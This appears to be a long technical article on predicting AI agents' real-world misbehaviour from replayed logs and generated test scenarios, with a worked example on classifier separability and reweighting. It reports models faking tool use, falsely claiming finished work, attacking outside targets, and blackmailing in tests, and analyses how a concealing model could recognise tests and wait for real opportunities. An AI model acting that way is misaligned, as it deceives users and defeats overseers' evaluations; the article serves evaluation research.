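The simulation predicted the large changes in the first two rows almost exactly, but in the last two rows it predicted a fall and the rate rose. The worst forecast, too low by a factor of 21, was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something.

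Williams and colleagues registered a first set of forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, then improved their method after the model's release and registered a second set on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. They later corrected two mistakes, both of which had favoured the simulation. Because of these changes, they don't count the simulation's advantage over the difficult prompts (p = 0.047) as a confirmed result.

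### Splitting the error into environment and prompts

A forecast can fail because the simulated environment differs from the real one, or because users' conversations have changed since the logs. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own traffic as well as on GPT-5.2's:

- Replays on GPT-5.4's own traffic have the right conversations, so any difference from the real rates comes from the environment.
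- The difference between replays on GPT-5.4's traffic and on GPT-5.2's comes from the conversations, because the model and the environment are the same.

The largest errors came mostly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference, since fixed, between the software they used to run the model and the software that serves users. OpenAI considers this good news because engineers can repair a simulator but can't stop users from changing their habits. Errors from the environment and from changes in user behavior can also cancel out, so an accurate forecast doesn't prove that both are small.

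### Whether near-parity went with accurate rates

The study comes closer than any other to measuring separability and behaviour together, but it mostly measures them on different runs. Williams and colleagues tested whether GPT-5.2 could recognise replays in chats, while the 21-fold error was for GPT-5.4. In coding, the 49.5% win rate comes from replays with GPT-5.5, whose real rates were not yet available. The check on behaviour used GPT-5.4 on its own sessions, and OpenAI describes its rates of misbehaviour as "just about, within error bars" of the real ones.

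A rough comparison is possible for one model, GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues list its rates for nine kinds of disallowed content, which appear to come from the same type of replay as the recognition test, with GPT-5.2 run on its own traffic. All nine are within a factor of about 1.5 of the rates in real use. For example, violent wrongdoing occurred at a rate of 26.2 per 100,000 in the replays and 24.9 in use, and harassment at 37.6 and 56.0. In this case, near-parity coincided with fairly accurate rates.

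The forecast that OpenAI could have made before releasing GPT-5.2, using GPT-5.1's traffic, was worse. It put the rate of violent wrongdoing at 6.2 per 100,000 conversations, a quarter of the real rate. With about 200,000 conversations per model, that is only a dozen or so cases, so chance may have added to the error. Still, the older conversations had a larger effect here than in the analysis of GPT-5.4, so a split based on one release may not hold for the next.

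Near-parity could not have ruled out the calculator-hacking error anyway. The difference between 1.7 and 35.2 cases per 100,000 is a TV of about 0.0003. If the sets were otherwise identical, a classifier two-sample test would need about 55 million held-out examples to detect it with 80% power, for the same reason as in the worked case of a rare harm. A good separability score can show that a simulation has no gross flaw, but finding errors in the rates of rare misbehaviour requires counting the misbehaviour itself.

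### WildChat as a public reference sample

People outside OpenAI can't replay its logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the experiment with WildChat, the public collection that several audit studies used in their reference samples. It contains a million conversations, dated April 2023 to May 2024, from people who got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for letting researchers publish their chats. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) gives further results.

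WildChat clearly differs from current use. Its conversations are two to three years old, older models wrote the earlier replies, and about two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages. In 3% of them, the user only says hello. The researchers didn't measure how separable it is from recent traffic, but a trained classifier could presumably tell the two apart easily.

Replays of 100,000 WildChat conversations still gave useful forecasts. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average across GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, compared with 1.75 for replays of recent traffic. They identified which of two models showed less of a given misbehaviour 63.9% of the time, significantly better than guessing. Sheahan and Carroll also found that GPT-5.1 calculator-hacked about as often in the WildChat replays as in deployment, although the old conversations could not have shown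 that habit.

These results fit the earlier experiments with known shifts, where a model sometimes performed almost as well on sets that a classifier could separate perfectly. Most of what distinguishes a 2023 chat doesn't affect whether a new model invents a fact. The forecasts are still rough. In Sheahan and Carroll's analysis, 95% of them were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That is accurate enough to separate common failures from very rare ones, but not to decide whether a particular rate is acceptable.

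The estimates were least accurate for behaviour that depends on tools and longer tasks. Sheahan and Carroll marked six kinds of misbehaviour as the most relevant to agents, including calculator hacking and false claims of having finished the work. They report errors about 37 times as large for these six as for the rest. This seems inconsistent with their average error of 3.6 for misaligned behaviour as a whole, so a few extreme ratios probably dominate the figure of 37. Larger errors for these six are still plausible, because WildChat contains almost no agentic work. The real rates also came from ChatGPT, so the comparison doesn't cover coding agents.

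Sheahan and Carroll also compared WildChat with Petri, whose audits are synthetic and concentrate on dramatic situations. They replayed 10,000 WildChat conversations with 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 to flag any misalignment. For the 11 models that also had published Petri scores, the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order.

Models can thus rank almost identically on two very different sets of scenarios. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations and don't choose between them. Ordinary chats may reveal a general tendency that also governs behaviour in high-stakes situations. Or Petri's overall scores may largely reflect ordinary failures, such as giving in to users too easily, in which case the agreement is weak evidence about high-stakes behaviour. Newer models may also do better on both sets. An OpenAI judge could favour OpenAI's models, although the order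 hardly changed when the researchers used another OpenAI judge.

### Rare events

Replayed logs contain only events that have already happened, at the rate they happened. OpenAI says its experiments could not measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe once in ten million conversations. A replay of one million conversations would have a 9.5% chance of containing at least one case, but a service with a billion conversations would have about a hundred.

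Finding a new kind of misbehaviour takes more cases than estimating how often a known one occurs, because someone has to notice it. Williams and colleagues assume that their automated search finds anything that occurs at least ten times in the sample. In 700,000 conversations, a kind that occurs once in 35,000 would appear about 20 times on average, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. They found no new kind in GPT-5.4's real traffic. The evidence that the search works is thin, because it is a single success in hindsight. A search of simulated GPT-5.1 traffic would have found calculator hacking, which was fairly common by then.

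Williams and colleagues suggest a statistical remedy for part of the problem as future work. A developer can replay more of the conversations that are likely to provoke misbehaviour, then reweight the results to correct for the oversampling. If one session in a thousand lets an agent delete customer data, the developer could include these sessions at a hundred times their natural rate and give each one a hundredth of the weight. This works only if the logs contain such sessions and the developer can recognise them.

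Constructed scenarios can test situations that don't appear in the logs. In Astra's replay of internal coding tasks, a monitor flagged 34 of 54,218 runs as seriously misaligned, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found no misbehaviour that was part of a larger plan. For the same system card, UK AISI gave Astra hard cybersecurity exercises in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, for example by trying to slip malicious code into other people's software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500.

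These results don't contradict each other, because an office worker's coding task seldom resembles a hacking exercise after several failed attempts. But a developer who had looked only at the replays would have had little reason to expect the second result. UK AISI's exercises also have a weakness, because Astra often considered that it might be in a simulation, and it is unclear whether it would have attacked targets it believed were real.

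### New tools and new uses

A new model often has new abilities. If a company connects its agent to a payment system in October, no conversation from September shows how the agent handles payments. Users may also give a more capable model longer and riskier jobs, and check its work less. Williams and colleagues caution that their results come from a series of fairly similar models and are no evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change of this kind.

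Usage also changes over time without any new tool. OpenAI replayed recent GPT-5.4 conversations before it released GPT-5.5 and warned that such estimates reflect a particular point in time. When Williams and colleagues tracked misbehaviour week by week, the typical variation during one model's deployment was larger than the change from one model to the next. Some of this variation came from OpenAI's updates to the system prompt. Williams and colleagues recommend replaying the newest traffic available, although an older, longer period covers seasonal changes.

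The measured distance between generated scenarios and real use depends on when the logs were collected. Scenarios that match logs from spring may differ from what users do in autumn. Scenarios generated for a tool that users don't have yet will score poorly on separability, even if they are the best available preparation for it.

### The safe-to-dangerous shift

Newer logs and better simulators can shrink these gaps, but according to a further argument from May 2026, one difference between tests and real use will always remain. A test has to be safe, so a developer limits what an untrusted model can do in it. A deployed agent has to be able to affect the world to be useful, and this gives it some power to do harm. The argument's term for this difference is the safe-to-dangerous shift.

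The shift matters most for a model that conceals its aims, behaves well whenever it might be in a test, and waits for a real opportunity. Such a model only needs to recognise a few real opportunities as ones that no test could contain, and it can behave well everywhere else. An AUC or a realism win rate averages over all situations, so it can be close to chance even when the few situations that matter are easy to recognise.

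The argument also applies to replays. The logs come from an earlier model, and in the coding experiment a simulator produces the tool results so that nothing real can break. If the new model has powers its predecessor lacked, the logs contain no situation in which a model could have misused them.

The same obstacle makes it hard to measure whether a model can recognise tests. The direct method would be to observe the new model in both real deployment and tests, but that requires deploying it first. A developer can instead check whether the model distinguishes an imitation deployment from an imitation test, but both are tests, and a capable model could correctly treat them as such. Probes of the model's activations don't solve the problem, because validating a probe also requires examples from real deployment.

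How much it matters that models can recognise tests depends on why they misbehave. It matters little for the failures that OpenAI counted, such as made-up facts and false claims about tools, because a model that makes these mistakes out of carelessness or a bad habit from training has no reason to hold them back during tests. If a model plans around its tests, a forecast from replays could be badly wrong, and the separability score would not reveal the error. A model might also behave differently in deployment without planning to hide anything, and then recognising tests would not be the main concern.

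### Partial answers, including human red-teaming

One reply is to argue from relative difficulty. If a model can't tell an imitation test from an imitation deployment, and that task is easier than telling a real test from a real deployment, the model should fail at the real task too. But to show that the imitation task is easier, the developer has to know how hard the real one is, which is the original question. A single overlooked detail could make the real task trivial.

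Researchers could also build a series of tests ranging from obviously artificial to highly realistic, and find the point at which the model stops recognising them as tests. Like the check with planted flaws, this would catch carelessness better than deliberate pretence, though keeping up a consistent pretence is harder than recognising the tests.

A more developed proposal, published as a follow-up to the argument, has trusted people take the untrusted model's place. They act as a red team, a group that plays the adversary, and may use safe AI assistance. The developer builds two environments. One imitates the evaluation as closely as possible. The other stands in for deployment and, because the team is trusted, gives it real powers such as running programs on shared computers and using the internet. The team explores both and tries to work out which is which. If skilled people can't, this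 is some evidence that a model of about the same ability couldn't either.

Language models are better than people at some parts of this task, especially at inferring where a text came from, so the proposal adds a provenance classifier. The developer fine-tunes a language model on the transcripts of the team's sessions, with the correct labels, so that it can pick up what the team overlooked. According to the proposal, an expert-level model probably could not resist this training, though it could easily give a false answer to a direct question. The classifier has to be tested on kinds of evaluation that were missing from its training data, or it may learn only which evaluations the developer built.

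The conclusion then assumes that the team and the classifier together are at least as good as the model at telling the environments apart, and that their task is similar enough to the one the model will face. Some differences between people and models make the estimate more cautious, because people may notice clues that a model never receives. Differences that favor the model are the dangerous ones. A model might use its feel for text to decide where to look next, and the classifier can't make up for this because it only sees what the team chose to explore.

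Red teams of experts are expensive, so the proposal includes cheaper steps for discarding bad evaluations early. A developer can train a classifier on the opening prompts alone, which carries no risk but covers very little of what an agent would see. Transcripts from a deployed model are better and add only a small risk, but such a model probably isn't trying hard to work out whether its situation is real.

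Even a successful red-team exercise would apply only to models up to roughly the level of human experts, and it would rule out only one strategy for hiding. A red team can also examine only a limited number of environments, while a widely used model may run a billion times. A model that waits needs only one run in which the situation is too elaborate for anyone to have staged.

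## A worked analysis of a training pool and test set from one generator

In the earlier example, a developer generates 10,000 scenarios with one model, trains an email agent on 9,000 of them and tests it on the other 1,000. The agent acts unsafely in 17 of the 1,000 test scenarios, or 1.7%, and the developer wants to know how far to trust that figure. The numbers are invented, except where a sentence names a study.

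The generator wrote 20 scenarios from each of 500 seeds, which are one-line task descriptions. The developer randomly assigned the seeds to training and testing. Two other sets serve as comparisons.

| Set | Size | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Training pool | 9,000 scenarios | 450 seeds |
| Test set | 1,000 scenarios | 50 seeds |
| Human-written set | 600 scenarios | 30 staff members |
| Deployment sample | 2,000 logged sessions | 100 users |

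### Choosing the unit and cleaning the data

The developer first decides to give the classifier the scenario as it stands before the agent acts: the system prompt, the tool definitions, the user's opening message and the contents of the mailbox. The user's request alone would be easy to compare but would leave out the mailbox. A full transcript would include the agent's replies, whose style can reveal which model wrote them. The mailbox contents are available only because the company keeps a snapshot for each logged session.

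Next, the developer removes trivial marks of source by putting all four sets into one file format, with the same date style and field order. The developer also removes names that only a generator would use. For example, two of the ATBench trajectories that Li and colleagues print, one safe and one unsafe, have a tool result with a field called "_injected_instruction". No real tool labels an attack this way, so a classifier could identify those scenarios as generated from the label alone.

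The sets also differ in their mix of tasks. Half of the generated scenarios involve forwarding a file, compared with a tenth of the human-written ones. The developer sorts every scenario into one of twelve task types and samples the same number of each type from both sources. This lowers the AUC between the pool and the human-written set from 0.96 to 0.93. The matched AUC measures how much the two sources differ within the same task type. To estimate behaviour in deployment, the developer uses the unmatched data, because the mix of tasks is part of what the agent will encounter.

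### Keeping near-copies on one side of the split

Scenarios from one seed resemble each other closely. For example, the pipeline in *AgentBoundary* (2026) turns each harmful task into four versions with the same topic and tools, which differ in whether the user has authorised the action and what its consequences would be. If a developer randomly assigned 90% of such a benchmark's scenarios to training, each test scenario would have a 99.9% chance of having at least one of its other three versions in the training data.

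Grouping matters for both the agent and the provenance classifier. The agent's 1.7% would be too low if it had trained on siblings of its test scenarios. For the classifier, the developer uses five-fold cross-validation and keeps each seed, staff member and user within a single fold.

Software libraries offer a method with a confusingly similar name, stratified cross-validation. It spreads every group evenly over the folds, as Tan and colleagues point out, which is the opposite of what the developer needs.

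### Training several classifiers

A weak classifier understates separability, so the developer trains three classifiers and adds a prompted judge. Every comparison with a human source uses 600 scenarios from each side, because more training data alone would raise a classifier's score.

| Classifier | Pool and test set | Pool and human-written set | Human-written set and deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
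| Logistic regression on word counts | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Decision trees on lengths and counts | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Fine-tuned small language model | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Prompted judge, one scenario at a time | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.61 |

The last column is the human baseline, which measures how well a classifier separates two sources of people's requests. The developer can compare 0.93 with this baseline. If the developer had used only the prompted judge, they would have concluded that the generated scenarios were moderately realistic.

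### Shuffling whole seeds

An AUC of 0.52 on 10,000 scenarios looks like a small but real difference. To check, the developer shuffles the "pool" and "test" labels, trains the classifiers again, records the best AUC and repeats this 1,000 times. The recorded scores form a null distribution, the range of scores that chance alone produces.

The result depends on whether the developer shuffles the labels of single scenarios or of whole seeds. If each scenario gets a label at random, the AUC has a standard deviation of about 0.0096, and an AUC of 0.52 or more comes up in about 2% of shuffles. But the developer assigned whole seeds to the two sets, and 20 scenarios from one seed carry much less information than 20 independent ones. If the scores of two scenarios from the same seed have a correlation of 0.2, the variance is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8 times as large. Shuffling whole seeds accounts for this.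 The standard deviation rises to 0.021, and an AUC of 0.52 or more comes up in about 17% of shuffles, so the developer has little evidence of a difference.

This result was expected, because randomly assigning seeds makes the pool and the test set samples from the same distribution. The comparison is still a useful check on the pipeline, since a clear difference would have meant that the two sets were handled differently, for example because only one was filtered.

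### Finding the field that gives the source away

To find out why the generated scenarios are so easy to tell from the human-written ones, the developer masks one field at a time, using the same placeholder in both sets. The developer retrains the classifier from scratch each time, because one trained on complete scenarios would react unpredictably to a missing field. The developer also shows the classifier each field on its own.

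| Field | AUC with this field masked | AUC with only this field visible |
|---|---|---|
| User's message | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Mailbox contents | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| System prompt | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| Tool definitions | 0.93 | 0.50 |

The right-hand column shows that either the message or the mailbox alone is almost enough for the classifier to separate the two sets. When one is masked, the classifier uses the other. Masking any single field lowers the AUC by at most 0.06, but masking both the message and the mailbox lowers it to 0.64. On their own, the single-field results could wrongly suggest that the difference is spread thinly over the whole scenario.

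Real generators seem to have the same weakness in the user's message. Three raters judged four aspects of ATBench trajectories for realism, and the user's requests had the lowest average, 4.02 out of 5, though the other three were only slightly higher. Li and colleagues' explanation matches Zhou and colleagues' finding that simulated customers gave all their information at once.

The developer can now change the generator's instructions for user messages and mailboxes. In the mailboxes, only differences that come from the environment rather than the task are worth removing.

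### What 0.52, 0.93 and 0.80 establish

By the AUC formula, the three scores imply total variation distances (TV) of at least 0.02, 0.63 and 0.37, respectively. The AUC of 0.52 means only that the agent's 1.7% unsafe rate is a reasonable estimate of its rate on new seeds from this generator, within the error that 50 seeds allow.

A classifier scores 0.80 even between the two human sources, so 0.93 should not be judged against 0.5. Staff members writing test tasks don't write like users in a hurry, and a classifier detects that difference. The gap between 0.93 and 0.80 suggests that generated scenarios differ from human-written ones by more than the two human sources differ from each other, but it doesn't prove this, because both distances are lower bounds and the true order could be reversed. Subtracting one score from the other also doesn't give the share of the difference that is due to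 generation.

The scores also don't determine which set is closer to deployment. That requires comparing the sets directly with the deployment sample, and the AUC between the test set and that sample is 0.91.

Real use changes over time. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) uses 81 models trained on 4.68 million prompts to measure how shifts in people's requests to a deployed model affect performance. The developer can add a second baseline by comparing two months of the company's own logs. If that comparison gives an AUC of 0.65, it makes little sense to require 0.5 from a generator.

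None of these figures shows whether the 1.7% is wrong for real users. For that, the developer has to bring in the agent's behaviour.

### Unsafe actions by classifier score

The developer sorts the test scenarios and the deployment sessions into five bands by their scores from the classifier that separates the two groups. Each scenario's score comes from a cross-validation fold whose training data excluded its seed. Each band's weight is its share of the deployment sessions divided by its share of the test scenarios. This is the density ratio for the whole band, which is steadier than a ratio for each scenario.

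| Band | Test scenarios | Deployment sessions | Weight | Unsafe runs in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (most like the test set) | 600 | 100 | 0.083 | 6 (1%) |
| 2 | 250 | 200 | 0.4 | 5 (2%) |
| 3 | 100 | 400 | 2 | 4 (4%) |
| 4 | 40 | 500 | 6.25 | 2 (5%) |
| 5 (most like deployment) | 10 | 800 | 40 | 0 (0%) |

The unsafe rate rises from 1% to 5% over the first four bands. The differences the classifier detects are therefore correlated with behaviour, at least in this sample of 17 unsafe runs. If the rate had been flat, the developer would have had some reason to think the differences were harmless. The tests for harmful shift address the same question, but they need new labels or repeated retraining.

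### Reweighting and the effective sample size

Multiplying each band's unsafe rate by its share of deployment and adding the results gives a new estimate for real use: 0.05 × 1% + 0.10 × 2% + 0.20 × 4% + 0.25 × 5% + 0.40 × 0% = 2.3%.

*Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) defines a deployment-weighted score for language models, in which each example counts according to how common its type is in deployment. The score's variance depends on the squares of the weights, so a few large weights can make the score very uncertain.

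The usual warning sign is the effective sample size (ESS), the number of equally weighted examples that would give about the same precision:

ESS = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

Here the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 18,000, so the ESS of the 1,000-scenario test is 1,000,000/18,000, or about 56. The ten scenarios in band 5 contribute 89% of the sum of squares. If the agent had acted unsafely in one of them, the estimate would have been 6.3% instead of 2.3%.

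*When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026), which uses weights to compare language models fairly, reports the ESS as a share of the sample for 120 comparisons. The median share was 0.897 and the lowest was 0.144. The paper treats the weights as a concern when the share is below 0.5, as it was in 5 of the 120. The developer's share is 0.056, lower than in any of those comparisons.

Reweighting works better when the sets overlap more, so it usually works worst where it is most needed. Suppose there were four bands, with 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the test set and 20%, 25%, 30% and 25% of deployment. The AUC would be about 0.66, no weight would exceed 2.5, and the ESS would be 723 out of 1,000.

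Weighting can also change which model looks best. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026) tests models on a small set drawn from a money-laundering benchmark. It keeps all the illicit cases, which make up only 0.12% of the full data in one version. The paper scores models by F1, which combines the share of illicit cases a model catches with the share of its alarms that are right. The model with the highest F1 on the small set, 50.6%, no longer ranked first after weighting the results to match the full data, and the rank correlation between the two orderings was 0.64. One configuration of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, fell from an F1 of 49.9% to 0.2457%, slightly below the 0.2460% it would have scored by flagging every case.

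Safety tests oversample danger in the same way, so weighting can reorder agents too.

### What weights cannot repair

A high ESS doesn't guarantee a good estimate. If the developer deletes the ten scenarios in band 5, the largest weights disappear and the ESS rises from 56 to 179. But the test set then has no scenarios from that band, which makes up 40% of deployment, so the estimate of 3.8% applies only to the other 60%.

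Similarly, *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) describes the case in which no sample reaches the event of interest. The estimator then returns zero, which gives no positive evidence about how likely the event is. The zero in band 5 is of this kind. With ten runs and no unsafe action, the 95% upper limit on the unsafe-action rate is still 26%.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates how often a model gives harmful answers using importance sampling, which draws rare outputs more often and then corrects for this with weights. Its estimates from 1,000 samples per question mostly agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. A similar method could help the developer measure the agent's unsafe rate within a scenario with fewer samples. It can't make up for missing kinds of scenario, because it only weights the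 model's outputs.

Weights also assume no concept shift between the two sets. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026), on language models that stand in for consumers in surveys, notes that reweighting corrects for a different mix of inputs where the sets overlap, but stays biased if responses to the same input differ. It argues for diagnosing the type of shift before correcting it, and for differing responses it points to methods that estimate a correction from labelled examples. For the email agent, getting those labels would mean having people grade a sample of real sessions.

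### Deployment sessions with no generated counterpart

To find out how much of real use the generator misses, the developer embeds the deployment sessions and the generated scenarios, then measures the distance from each session to the closest scenario in the training pool.

The developer uses the test set to choose a cut-off for "close", since its seeds don't appear in the pool. The cut-off is the distance that 5% of test scenarios exceed. Of the 2,000 deployment sessions, 640 (32%) exceed it. As a baseline, 12% of sessions are farther than the cut-off from every other user's sessions, so some real use is unusual even compared with other real use.

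Band 5 contains 600 of the 640 sessions that have no close match in the pool. The ten test scenarios in that band stand for 800 sessions, so three-quarters of the sessions they represent have no close match, and the weight of 40 was partly a guess. Even if the developer knew that the unsafe rate was exactly 2% in the 68% of sessions that have a close match, the overall rate could be anywhere between 1.4% and 33.4%.

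The developer can use this count, unlike a low ESS, to decide what to do next. Of 50 sessions drawn at random from the 640, 30 are long threads in which several people ask for different things, and none of the 500 seeds describes such a thread. The developer can write new seeds, replay all 640 sessions with simulated tools, and have people grade the results. If no replay contains an unsafe action, the 95% upper limit on the share of sessions in this group with an unsafe action is about 0.5%, or somewhat higher because the sessions come from a limited number of users.

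The count can also miss differences in what sessions require. Embeddings measure overall similarity, so "send Marta the contract" and "don't send Marta the contract yet" can lie very close together. A session may have a near neighbour in the pool that calls for the opposite action.

### A real pipeline that made both sets

*AgentDoG* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard model, which reads an agent's transcript and labels it safe or unsafe. Its developers at Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory generated more than 100,000 transcripts, of which about 52% passed quality checks. The same pipeline produced the first release of ATBench, a test set of 500 transcripts. Several of the checks in the worked example appear in the paper or in Li and colleagues' later paper on ATBench, and others do not:

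- **Grouped split.** The training data and ATBench use separate tool libraries, with 2,292 tool definitions on the test side. Because the safe and unsafe variants of one plan share their tools, this split also keeps them together. Both sets still draw on the same list of risk types.
- **Outside test sets.** Liu and colleagues also test on R-Judge and ASSE-Safety, two benchmarks from other research groups. Li and colleagues describe R-Judge as built from real agent records.
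- **Realism.** Raters gave ATBench transcripts an average of 4.09 out of 5, but they rated no real transcripts for comparison.
- **Provenance classifier and deployment sample.** The experiments in the two papers include neither. Li and colleagues caution that the distribution of their transcripts "should not be treated as identical" to that of deployed agents.

The outside test sets allow a rough check for a home advantage. The table shows how often three models labelled transcripts correctly. AgentDoG is the four-billion-parameter version, and Qwen3-235B is a much larger general model that was not trained on data from the pipeline.

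| Test set | AgentDoG | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | 91.8% | 90.8% | 85.1% |
| ASSE-Safety | 80.4% | 77.4% | 77.6% |
| ATBench, first release | 92.8% | 90.0% | 84.6% |
| ATBench, later release (1,000 transcripts) | 64.0% | 69.0% | 59.2% |

On the first release of ATBench, AgentDoG led GPT-5.2 by 2.8 points, about the same as on ASSE-Safety, so it had no obvious advantage from training on data from ATBench's generator. But ATBench's labels came from a majority vote of four models, including GPT-5.2, with people reviewing the contested cases. GPT-5.2's score is therefore probably too high, which could hide an advantage for AgentDoG.

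The later release has longer transcripts and risks that take effect several turns after they enter. AgentDoG lost 28.8 points on it, Qwen3-235B lost 25.4 and GPT-5.2 lost 21.0. Most of AgentDoG's drop is probably due to the harder test, because Qwen3-235B lost nearly as much without training on the earlier pipeline's data. The rest could come from AgentDoG having learned habits of that pipeline.

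Li and colleagues tested this more directly by training a small model on 2,000 new transcripts from their generator. Its accuracy on R-Judge rose from 81.0% to 87.6%. Training on generated data can evidently improve accuracy on data from other sources, even if a classifier could easily tell the two apart. However, this model judges transcripts, and such a model is easier to test than an agent that acts.

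### When the agent itself trains on scenarios like the test

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case at Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes blackmailed or sabotaged people in fictional tests that offered it an unethical way to reach its goal. The researchers generated tens of thousands of scenarios with a similar structure and trained the model on transcripts in which the assistant didn't take the unethical option.

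Training on about 10,000 such transcripts lowered the average rate of misconduct on three tests from 22% to 15%. With the same kind of scenario but replies in which the assistant explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%. A provenance classifier given only the scenarios could not have predicted the difference between 15% and 3%, because the change was in the replies.

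The improvement was also narrow, since training on scenarios close to the test did not reduce misconduct on Anthropic's held-out automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues also trained on a second dataset that looked nothing like the test. In it, a user faces the ethical dilemma and asks the model for advice, and the model has no tools. Training on 3 million tokens of this data improved test results as much as training on about 85 million tokens of the test-like scenarios, and the model trained on the advice data did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour.

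A classifier would presumably have separated the advice conversations from the test almost perfectly, and the test-like scenarios much less well. A developer who chose the set that was harder to separate from the test would have picked the worse training data. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the test-like scenarios. Its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model.
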